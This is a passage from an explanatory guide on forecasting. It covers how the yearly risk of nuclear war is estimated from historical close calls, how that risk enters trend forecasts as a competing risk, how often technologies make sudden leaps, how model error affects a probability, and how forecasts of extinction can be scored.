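| 1 in 10 | 2.5% | 12% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25% | 82% | 87% |

One opinion implies ten times the risk of the other. Surviving all 20 incidents is 6.7 times as likely if the lower figure is right, so a forecaster who began undecided should now be 87% confident in it. That forecaster's average estimate of the yearly risk falls from 1.4% to 0.53%. Someone who began 90% sure of the higher figure would still give it 57% and estimate a yearly risk of 1.5%. The 20 safe outcomes are useful evidence, but they aren't enough to settle a disagreement between people who started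 with very different views.

Real incidents are not equally dangerous, so it is better to estimate the probability of escalation separately for each one. The yearly risk is then the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of years. Hellman thinks around 25% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the Soviet submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, if the reports are correct. If the other 19 incidents each had a 1% chance, the sum is 0.44 and the yearly risk is 0.54%. More than half of that risk comes from B-59, and the account of that incident is disputed. If B-59 also gets 1%, the yearly risk is 0.25%.

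Forecasters should judge an incident by how dangerous it looked before anyone knew how it would end. Someone who rates an alarm as harmless because nothing came of it, and then lowers the estimate again because there was no war, has used the same evidence twice. Forecasters must also estimate the probability of the same event throughout, because a general war would take several more steps than the firing of one torpedo.

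Critics call such figures guesswork. Spencer Graves, who proposes combining the time between incidents with subjective probabilities of escalation, once heard this objection from someone who said they would not speculate. He replied that people who refuse to give a number act as though the chance were negligible, which he considers an unrealistic speculation too. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks that a fuller list of close calls can help set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies cannot produce precise estimates.

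### Hellman's tree for a Cuban crisis

In 2008 Hellman published an event tree for one route to nuclear war, a new crisis over Cuba. He explains the steps in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Step | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis | 3 events in 50 years | 6% a year |
| A major crisis follows | 1 of the 3 events | 1 in 3 |
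| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 10% to 50% |
| Full-scale war follows | Judgement | 10% to 50% |

The three events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Multiplying the first two steps gives a 2% chance of a crisis each year. Multiplying by the other two steps as well gives a yearly probability of 0.02% to 0.5% for the whole sequence.

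The third step shows how much people can disagree about a single incident. President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted both advisers' views because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops in Cuba could have used against an American invasion. That is a good reason to doubt Bundy's 1%, but it doesn't show that the right figure is at least 10%. Using 1% would lower the bottom of Hellman's range to 0.002%.

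Hellman regards his range as a lower bound because it excludes every other way a war could start. Even so, he calculates that a risk in this range is as great as that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

He now uses a rougher method, which he thinks leaves less room for error and unconscious bias. He argues that a risk of 10% a year is too high, because we would have needed extraordinary luck to last this long. He considers 0.1% too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would contain about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully. He therefore estimates the risk at about 1% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he reports that the vast majority of the roughly 1,000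 people he has asked agreed that 10% was too high and 0.1% too low.

The upper limit of 10% a year is sound, since at that rate the chance of 66 years without full-scale war is about one in 1,000. The lower limit of 1% depends on the chance that a crisis like 1962 leads to full-scale war, which Hellman (2022) puts at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, one crisis every 66 years gives a yearly risk of only 0.15%. For such crises alone to produce a yearly risk of 1%, two in three would have to end in full-scale war. Hellman's lower limit therefore holds only if crises like 1962 are very likely to escalate or other sources, such as false alarms, add a lot of risk.

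### Estimates from false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree only for wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. They had better data than most, including counts of American alarms. When a sensor indicates an attack, American officers hold a conference to check it, and from 1977 to 1983 they held between 43 and 255 of these a year. If another type of sensor also indicates an attack, they hold a second, more serious conference, which happened either twice a year or not at all. The last stage brings in the president, and no American alarm is known to have reached it.

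Barrett and colleagues ran the tree 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range. In their main version, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. The average risk was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. In another version, leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis. The average was then 1% and the median 0.3%, with 90% of the results between 0.001% and 5%. The averages are higher than the medians because a few runs produced very high risks. The average is the right single number for next year's risk because it weights each possible rate by its probability.

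The tree has the least data for the steps that matter most. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a head of state to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. For steps like this they started with a uniform prior, which, after one case without a launch, puts the chance of a launch next time at one in three. That is far higher than most historians of the incident would accept. Barrett and colleagues warn that such priors probably overstate some of the risks, although the tree also leaves out other ways for the system to fail.

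They also ran into the problem with counting close calls. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because the formula gave each alarm a higher chance of reaching the president when fewer had ended safely. In reality, repairing a faulty sensor would not make leaders more likely to believe the other sensors.

As a check, they calculated that 37 years without such a war ruled out an average risk above 8% a year. Their estimates were below that limit, but so is almost any estimate a forecaster might seriously propose.

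### An estimate for the whole Cold War

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) covered three routes to nuclear war: crises, mishaps, and a conventional war that turned nuclear. For mishaps, he started from a list of 20 incidents, nearly all American, and doubled it to allow for Soviet ones. He then weighted each incident by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. A mishap during a crisis counted as one unit, a mishap in peacetime as half, and a false warning of incoming missiles as five. The total came to 100 units.

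In those 100 units, Lundgren counted one real mistake, Petrov's satellite alarm of 1983, because he thought the Soviet system had failed and one man had made up for the failure. His prior was equivalent to half a mistake in five units. Adding the record gives 1.5 mistakes in 105 units, or a 1.4% chance of a mistake per unit. He then multiplied this chance by his own estimates of how likely each kind of mistake was to lead to war, which ranged from 10% to 76%.

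Lundgren estimated a 34.9% chance of a nuclear war from mishaps during the Cold War. If the same years could be rerun many times with the same dangers, about 35% of the reruns would include such a war. Including crises raises the estimate to 44.3%, or 1.3% a year. Lundgren then allowed for the possibility of a conventional war, and of a crisis in the late 1970s or the 1980s, when both sides were readier to launch on warning. This raised the estimate to 60.9%, or 2.1% a year.

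Petrov's alarm affects Lundgren's estimate more than any other incident. Without it, his figure for mishaps would fall from 34.9% to 14.6%, and his combined figure for mishaps and crises would fall from about 1.3% to 0.7% a year. Lundgren gave Petrov's superiors a 30% chance of launching if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. That is too high if Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions, and later research has made the incident look less dangerous.

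Lundgren tried halving or doubling all ten of his main assumptions at once. The resulting chance of war during the Cold War ranged from 16.4% to 94.7%, or roughly 0.4% to 6.5% a year. He argued that this range does not entitle people to believe whatever they like, and that the average is still the best estimate. That is fair if his assumptions are as likely to be too low as too high, but his treatment of Petrov suggests that at least one is too high.

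### Borrowing a ratio from industry

Another approach estimates the risk from the ratio of close calls to accidents, without judging individual incidents. In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Turchin cites research from several industries that found 50 to 100 close calls for every accident. He also mentions surveys with ratios of 300, 600 and even 3,000 to 1. He chooses 100 to 1 and assumes about one close call a year, counting epidemics as well as nuclear alarms. He concludes that a global catastrophe could happen in the next 50 to 100 years if safety does not improve.

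Turchin picked the low ratio because the most dangerous kind of close call will cause most of the catastrophes. A reader objected that with only two kinds, nuclear and biological, there was little reason to expect either to have a ratio as low as 100 to 1. The reader later accepted Turchin's reason for focusing on the most dangerous kind, but still wanted a better way to find the ratio.

The same reader calculated how much the chance of a nuclear winter depends on the assumed frequency of close calls and the share of them that end in one. The world had spent about 44 of the previous 70 years in a cold war, which is equivalent to 63 years per century. With one close call in each of those years and one nuclear winter per 100 close calls, the expected number of nuclear winters is 0.63 per century, which means about a 47% chance of at least one. With one close call every ten cold-war years and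 one nuclear winter per 3,000 close calls, the chance is 0.21%.

A ratio also works only if people count close calls the same way in both fields. The industrial figures come from firms with their own reporting rules, while the lists of nuclear incidents run from 13 entries to 60. At one war per 100 close calls, those lists give yearly risks of 0.16% and 0.74% over 81 years. Turchin thinks the public knows of only about one nuclear close call in ten, which would multiply both figures by ten. But if there had been 600 close calls, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war would be about 1 in 400. Either there were far fewer, or most were much less dangerous than the ratio implies.

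### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Event | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later work | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Average 2%; 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, alarms believed only in a crisis | Same | Average 1%; 0.001% to 5% |
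| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1%; 0.4% to 6.5% |

Beard compared several of these estimates, along with a 2015 expert survey that put the yearly chance of a nuclear war capable of causing human extinction at about 0.05%. Beard concluded that the yearly chance of a nuclear war is probably around 0.1% and could be considerably higher. But the estimates are for different events, so a number in the middle doesn't estimate the chance of any one of them. They are also hard to reconcile, since Barrett and colleagues' average of 2% for false alarms alone is twice Hellman's figure for full-scale war from every cause.

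Asking people for a probability directly avoids building a tree. For *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project run during the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, forecasters put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022 at 0.35%. They thought the most likely cause was an accident or a false alarm. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045 and how particular policies would change it. Comparing these probabilities with the table requires converting them to yearly ones. A 10% chance by 2045, for example, would imply about 0.5% a year.

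Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study to measure how far skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists disagree about nuclear use and its consequences. Wide disagreement shows that the probability is uncertain. Even if they agreed closely, their estimate could be wrong, because most of them have read about the same few incidents.

Baum and colleagues declined to estimate a probability from their 60 incidents because they thought it would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably produce a badly mistaken answer. The National Academies committee did no risk analysis of its own either, and noted that Hellman's rougher method has not been widely tested.

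A forecaster who still needs a number can reasonably use about 0.5% a year for a nuclear war, and treat anything from 0.15% to 1.5% as plausible. The judged list of 20 incidents gives 0.54%, Lundgren's estimate without Petrov gives 0.7% for the more dangerous Cold War years, and the broad prior gives 0.55% from the quiet record. These estimates are not independent, because they all draw on the same 81 years. The chance that somebody uses even a single nuclear weapon must be higher than the chance of a large war, but the incidents do little to show how much higher.

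The committee suggests that comparing risks may be more useful to decision makers than estimating their absolute size. Barrett and colleagues, for example, calculated how the risk would change if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check an alarm. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. When they assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.03%. Moving the submarines lowers the risk in both versions, to a third in one and a tenth in the other.

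## Putting a catastrophe into a trend forecast

When forecasters extend a trend, they usually describe a future in which no catastrophe happens. To include the risk of nuclear war, they can first forecast the trend assuming nothing interrupts it, then add war as a competing risk. Competing risks are events where the first to happen prevents the others.

### Which event comes first

Suppose a forecaster thinks the first commercial fusion power station has a 7% chance of opening in any year if no catastrophe occurs. The milestone's hazard rate, *h*, is then 0.07, and the chance that the station opens within 20 years is 1 − exp(−1.4), or 75%. Suppose also that a catastrophe that would end the work for good has a hazard rate, *c*, of 0.01, Hellman's estimate for full-scale nuclear war.

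The chance that neither event has happened by time *u* is exp(−(*h* + *c*)*u*). In the next short slice of time, d*u*, the station opens with probability *h* d*u*. The chance that it opens in that slice, with no catastrophe before it, is therefore *h* exp(−(*h* + *c*)*u*) d*u*. Adding up the slices from now until time *t* gives

*h*/(*h* + *c*) × (1 − exp(−(*h* + *c*)*t*)).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two events happens by time *t*, and *h*/(*h* + *c*) is the chance that the milestone comes first. With these numbers, those chances are 80% within 20 years and 7 in 8. Multiplying them gives a 70% chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years, down from 75%.

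Out of 1,000 possible 20-year histories, the station opens first in about 698, the catastrophe comes first in 100, and neither happens in the other 202. Without the catastrophe, the station would have opened in 753. The difference is only 55 because in 45 of the 100 histories where the catastrophe comes first, the station would not have opened within the 20 years anyway.

Multiplying the 75% by the 82% chance of 20 years without a catastrophe gives 62%, which is too low because it leaves out 81 histories in which the station opened before the catastrophe. The forecast was right in those histories.

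Medical statisticians use the same calculation because a patient who dies of one disease cannot later die of another. They call the result the cumulative incidence. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains that one minus the cumulative incidence includes people who had the competing event, so it is not the chance of avoiding both events. In the fusion example, the 30% of histories without a power station include the 10% that ended in catastrophe.

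A real trend rarely gives a milestone the same chance of arriving each year. The general formula adds up the same slices but lets the rates change over time. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality* applies it to HIV patients who may die or leave treatment. If a trend puts a milestone exactly 15 years away, the chance of reaching it is just the chance that no catastrophe happens first, which is exp(−0.15), or 86%.

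The formula also assumes that the two events are independent, so that a world at greater risk of war is no quicker or slower to reach the milestone. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this assumption untestable for cancer patients, because nobody can observe when a patient who died of one cause would have died of another. Forecasters can at least check how much it matters. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense, with a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, or calm, with none. If tension speeds up research, so that the milestone's hazard is 10% in the tense world and 4% in the calm one, the chance of reaching it within 20 years is 65%. If tension slows research instead, and the two hazards are swapped, the chance is 67%. The assumption makes little difference in this example, though it would matter more if progress towards the milestone itself made war likely.

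### When the trend resumes

Extinction would end every human trend, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could start again. Suppose only one such catastrophe happens, and it stops all progress on fusion for ten years, after which the yearly chance returns to 7%.

The station still opens before any catastrophe in 698 of the 1,000 histories. In another 69, a catastrophe comes in the first ten years, before the station opens, which leaves some time for the work to resume. The station opens by year 20 in about 22 of those. That makes about 720 histories, or a 72% chance of opening by year 20. This is between the 70% chance if any catastrophe would end the work and the 75% chance with no catastrophe.

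| Years from now | Nothing interrupts | Catastrophe delays the milestone ten years | Catastrophe ends the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 97% | 96% | 86% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 87% |

A catastrophe that delays a trend by ten years lowers a ten-year forecast as much as one that ends the trend. The delay hardly affects a forecast for a century, but a catastrophe that ends the trend keeps the probability of reaching the milestone below 7 in 8 however long people wait. This limit is lower for a slower milestone. If the milestone and the catastrophe each have a 1% chance per year, the probability of reaching the milestone can never exceed one half.

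A forecaster who is unsure which kind of catastrophe to expect can combine the two. If one in ten catastrophes would end the trend and the rest would delay it, the chance for 20 years is 71.8%. The proportion of each kind matters only for forecasts several decades ahead.

### How long interruptions have lasted

The ten-year delay is invented, but the history of economic output gives some idea of how long real delays are. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) describes a hypothetical economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to American output per head since 1880 and uses it to predict output in 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5% too high, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War.

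Twenty years later, the same economist described the Depression as remarkable for being temporary. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) shows American output per head falling by nearly 20% in four years but passing its previous peak by 1939. However, the 1929 forecast fits the newer data less well. Average growth was 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007, so extending the earlier rate to 2007 would have given a figure about 30% too low. Neither set of data shows lasting damage, but the near-perfect fit of the 1995 exercise depended partly on its data and its end date.

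The United States is also a lucky case. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) located the fighting in wars since 1870 and found that the country had never been a war site, excluding remote islands. Nor had Sweden. A typical country was a war site in about 6% of years, and a war of average intensity lowered its output by almost 10% relative to the earlier trend. A forecaster who concludes from American history that world wars do little harm to economies is generalizing from a country that was largely spared fighting on its own territory.

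Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, estimate that West German output fell by 38% a year from 1944 to 1946, or 62% in total. Output per head then returned to its extended 1900–1913 trend. But it had also been below that trend throughout the interwar years, so a forecast made in 1913 by extending the trend would have been too high for decades before it became accurate.

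They argue that Germany recovered quickly because the war had done less damage to its factories than people think. Industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936. From the middle of 1944, Allied bombers had concentrated on power, fuel and railways, which left factories standing but short of coal, so they could produce again once supplies returned.

Studies of larger groups of wars differ on how typical this was. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) examined 32 cases and found that the effects of defeat on a country's power faded within 15 to 20 years, a pattern they called the phoenix factor. A later test, *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, finds that the most developed countries recovered within a generation, less developed ones regained only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty.

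Recent studies cover many smaller wars and find worse outcomes. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Monetary Fund, used 170 outbreaks of conflict between 1946 and 2024 and found that output was about 7% lower after five years and still lower after ten. *The Economic Consequences of War* puts the average fall at 13%, with no recovery within a decade. Balima and colleagues think their estimate of the loss may be smaller because they compared countries at war only with countries that had no war in the same period.

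The delays also vary widely around the average. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2022-23* compared countries after wars with similar countries that had stayed at peace. Output per head returned to the peaceful countries' trend within five years in 29% of cases, and in almost half it was still below that trend after 25 years. More than half of all civil wars led to another war within six years, which helps explain the slow recoveries.

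A forecaster can use that spread instead of a single delay. Suppose 29% of interruptions last five years, 21% last fifteen, and the other half end the trend. The fusion plant then has a 71% chance of opening within 20 years and a 91% chance within 50. Treating every slow recovery as an ending is pessimistic, since a poorer country can still build things, but a large nuclear war would probably be harder to recover from than these wars were. The Marshall Plan brought capital into Europe from a country whose factories were intact, and after a war between the largest economies there might be no country able to help.

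### What the fitted trend already contains

The long-run average American growth rate of about 2% a year already includes the effects of the Depression and both world wars. A forecaster who starts from that average and subtracts something for future recessions counts recessions twice.

Suppose a country grows by 2.2% a year in peacetime, wars on its soil begin in 2% of years, and each war permanently lowers output by 10%. The 2% is calculated from Federle and colleagues' data, in which a country is a war site in 6% of years and the average war lasts three years. The wars lower average growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, so growth over the whole record averages 2.0%. If the forecaster fits 2.0% and then subtracts another 0.2 points for war, the forecast for 50 years ahead will be about 9% too low.

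The opposite mistake is to fit a trend to peaceful years and make no allowance for war. If the record covered only the peaceful years, the fitted rate would be 2.2%, and the forecaster would have to reduce it to account for future wars. A forecast therefore needs an extra allowance for ordinary wars only if the record has fewer of them than the forecaster expects in future.

Years of recovery can mislead too. West German output grew by nearly 8% a year in the 1950s, a rate that would have increased it about tenfold in 30 years. But much of that growth was a return to the country's earlier growth path, and it slowed as the country caught up. Jones found the same pattern in Japan. A trend fitted to the 1950s alone would overstate long-run growth because the data include the recovery but not the crash before it.

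The record of output contains no nuclear war between major powers, so adding a 1% yearly chance of one does not count anything twice. Adding Clauset's estimate of a war as large as the Second World War every 161 years to a trend that already includes that war would count war damage twice. If a country's trend runs through the 1940s, the adjustment should include only the additional damage that nuclear weapons would do.

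### Breaks upward

A trend can also jump ahead. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020), the forecasting group AI Impacts collected figures for 38 technological trends in about 21 areas, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of explosives.

They measured a break, which they call a discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

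They counted breaks of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. Some trends were too noisy or short to extrapolate reliably, so they also judged whether each break was clearly outside any plausible continuation of its trend.

| Size of break | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 | 88 |
| More than 100 years | 15 | 39 |
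| More than 100 years and clearly off the trend | 12 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 breaks in the last row, including the first nuclear weapons. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Another of the ten events was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858. Before that, messages took more than a week to cross by ship.

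On average, each trend had a large, clear break about once in a thousand years, or 0.1% a year. This is a loose upper limit, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain breaks. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02% a year, but most of those years come from ancient centuries with poor data.

A 0.1% chance of such a jump barely changes the fusion forecast. If the jump would open the power station at once, *h* rises from 7% to 7.1% and the probability rises from 69.8% to 70.3%. Jumps matter much more for a milestone that the ordinary trend would not reach for a century. They raise the chance of reaching it within 20 years from about zero to 1.8%, even after allowing for the catastrophe.

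A break is also a reason to reconsider the growth rate. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a break. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who treat a break as a one-off gain and continue at the old rate will again forecast too low.

Whether something counts as a break depends on the curve the forecaster expected and the quantity measured. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a trend that assumed steady or exponential growth. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram but showed no clear gain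 in destruction per dollar. A forecaster should therefore measure breaks in whatever quantity defines the milestone.

Some breaks in a trend could have been predicted from a different trend. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly far enough to compete. Someone following both the speed and the range of aircraft could have foreseen the jump, which was not visible in the smooth trend of ship speeds.

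Records of the best result so far also cannot show a sudden drop. After the Egyptians built the Great Pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. A chart of the tallest structure ever built shows a flat line for that period, and would look the same if builders had lost the necessary skills.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not looking for breaks. Its author judged that 12 of them had a big break and guessed that a third of those would survive closer study. From this, the author put the chance that a technology ever has a large, clear break at around 10%, and the chance that the break comes in any given year, if there is one, at 1%. The product is again 0.1% a year.

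This agreement is weaker than it looks. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that, of the eight technologies covered by both, the post had rated seven as plausible big breaks but the study had confirmed only three. The commenter also pointed out that a broad category such as robotics is more likely to contain a break than a narrow one such as condoms. The 1% also comes only from technologies that had a break, so applying it to an arbitrary trend would repeat the survivorship error.

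Another commenter doubted that the distinction is useful, since a few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly for years while everyone else is taken by surprise. They asked whether progress in large ships was continuous "from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs". This is a good objection to using such studies to predict how a society will cope with a new technology, but it matters less to a forecaster who only needs the date of a milestone.

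### The chance that the model is wrong

So far the calculation has taken the forecaster's model for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a probability, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

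Their example is a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

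A 1 in 1,000 chance that an analysis is flawed is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One analysis of the danger from a particle collider had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole analysis about a 0.3% chance of error.

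Ord and colleagues' main example of a real flaw is the safety case for that collider, which relied on Hut and Rees's argument from cosmic rays. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the flaw was in the objection. The example supports Ord and colleagues' general point either way, because one of the two published arguments was wrong.

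Trend forecasts can fail in the same way. West Germany's output once fell by more than 45% in two years. Suppose a forecaster models a country's annual growth as a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 5 points, with each year independent of the others. Under this model, a 45% fall in output over four years would be nearly seven standard deviations below average, with a probability of less than one in 100 billion.

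Now suppose the forecaster allows a 5% chance that the bell curve is the wrong model. If it is, Barro's record of economic disasters is a better guide, and it implies about a 0.3% chance per country per year of a fall of at least 45%. The probability of such a fall becomes 0.05 × 0.003, or about one in 6,700 a year. Practically all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the bell curve more precise would not improve the forecast.

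Model error has much less effect on moderate probabilities. Ord and colleagues suggest that it might turn 10% into 10.001%, though the change can be larger if the model is shaky. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail:

- Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity.
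- American scientists expected a 1954 nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

For a trend, the theory is that whatever drove past growth will continue, the model is the choice of curve, and the calculations include the data. If the forecaster thinks these have a 95%, 95% and 99% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 89%. If the milestone has a 50% chance when any of them is wrong, the fusion forecast drops from 70% to 68%.

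When a model gives a probability of one in 100 billion, more uncertainty about the model should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. In the middle of the range, more uncertainty could just as easily lower a probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper might be mistaken. Even if there were a 90% chance of that, the safety report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

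The weak point is the chance of the event if the argument fails, which they admit nobody knows how to estimate for a particle collider. They argued that setting it below 0.15% without a good reason would be overbold. But most mistakes in a safety report would leave its conclusion true, since a wrong calculation does not make black holes more dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) extends their argument and concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed. The actual risk could be lower. Forecasters of wars and economies are better placed because they have other records, such as Barro's, to use when a model fails.

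### Reporting the forecast

The most common mistake is to quote a conditional forecast as if it were unconditional. The 75% for fusion is the chance that the station opens if nothing interrupts the work. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* warns about the same error in medicine. Researchers who ignore competing events estimate the probability in "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist", and some have reported it as a patient's real chance.

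Adjusting twice is harder to notice. Someone who takes the 70% from another forecaster, assumes it leaves out catastrophes, and applies the formula again will get 65%. This can easily happen with surveys, because some experts allow for war when they answer and others do not. It is best to ask the experts. If that isn't possible, their long-range answers can help show whether they included catastrophes. Anyone who gives the milestone a 99% chance within a century cannot have included a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends the trend, since that would keep the answer below 88%.

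Risks can also overlap. A forecaster who adds separate rates for nuclear war, war between great powers and the collapse of world trade will count one large war three times. The rates should be for the first interruption of any kind, or for events defined so that no disaster counts as more than one of them. Similarly, if a rate already averages over several models of nuclear risk, the forecaster does not need to raise it further to allow for the chance that one of those models is wrong.

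Publishing both figures and the catastrophe rate lets readers substitute their own rate. If a 20-year forecast gives a 75% chance when nothing interrupts the work, a catastrophe rate of 0.15% a year lowers it to 74%, 0.5% to 73%, and 1.5% to 67%. A tenfold disagreement about the risk of nuclear war therefore changes the forecast by only seven points.

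## Scoring forecasts that nobody may be left to check

Readers usually judge forecasters by their track records. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to check the forecasts, whoever gave it the lowest probability will always have the best record, whatever the true risk was.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true risk of human extinction is 1% a year, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 1%.

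| | Always says 0% | Always says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a year without extinction | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Score in the year of extinction | 1 | 0.9801 |
| Average over all outcomes | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

The 1% forecaster is right and scores slightly better on average. But people can only calculate the first row, so anyone who checks will find the 0% forecaster ahead. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens, but this harsher rule would not help because nobody could apply it after extinction.

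Even when people would survive to correct the ranking, it can stay wrong for a long time. If the same two people had been forecasting nuclear use since 1945, the 0% forecaster would now lead by 0.0081. A single attack would set that forecaster back by 0.0199 relative to the other, erasing the lead gained over 199 quiet years. If the true risk is 1% a year, the 1% forecaster should eventually win, but 81 years is too short to count on that.

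The opposite bias appears when people look at forecasts only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with one who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. The exaggerator's average squared error was about ten times as large over all the observations, but smaller on the most extreme 5% (1.61 against 2.12). After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, the public similarly looked only at the forecasts that preceded the disaster. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn people, though they were later acquitted.

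*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* recommends grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave, never by what happened. Someone checking a forecaster would collect every event that person gave a 1% chance and see whether about one in 100 happened. This works for ordinary rare events, but a group of only extinction forecasts would always show zero occurrences.

### Markets and long-range questions

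In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 4 cents normally suggests a 4% chance. But nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on extinction, so that contract is worth nothing to a buyer even if the risk is high. Survivors of a smaller war might not collect either, since the market could close, as some stock exchanges did in past wars. If the chance of a huge nuclear war by 2100 were 4%, and buyers saw a one in four chance of collecting usable money if it happened, they would pay only 1 cent for the contract.

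Prices can also be too high. Someone who thinks the risk is zero can sell the contract for 1 cent, but has to set aside 99 cents until 2100 in case it pays out. If the market pays no interest, the seller earns a total of about 1% over more than 70 years, so few people would bother to correct the price. The price could therefore be 1 cent whether the true risk is 4% or zero.

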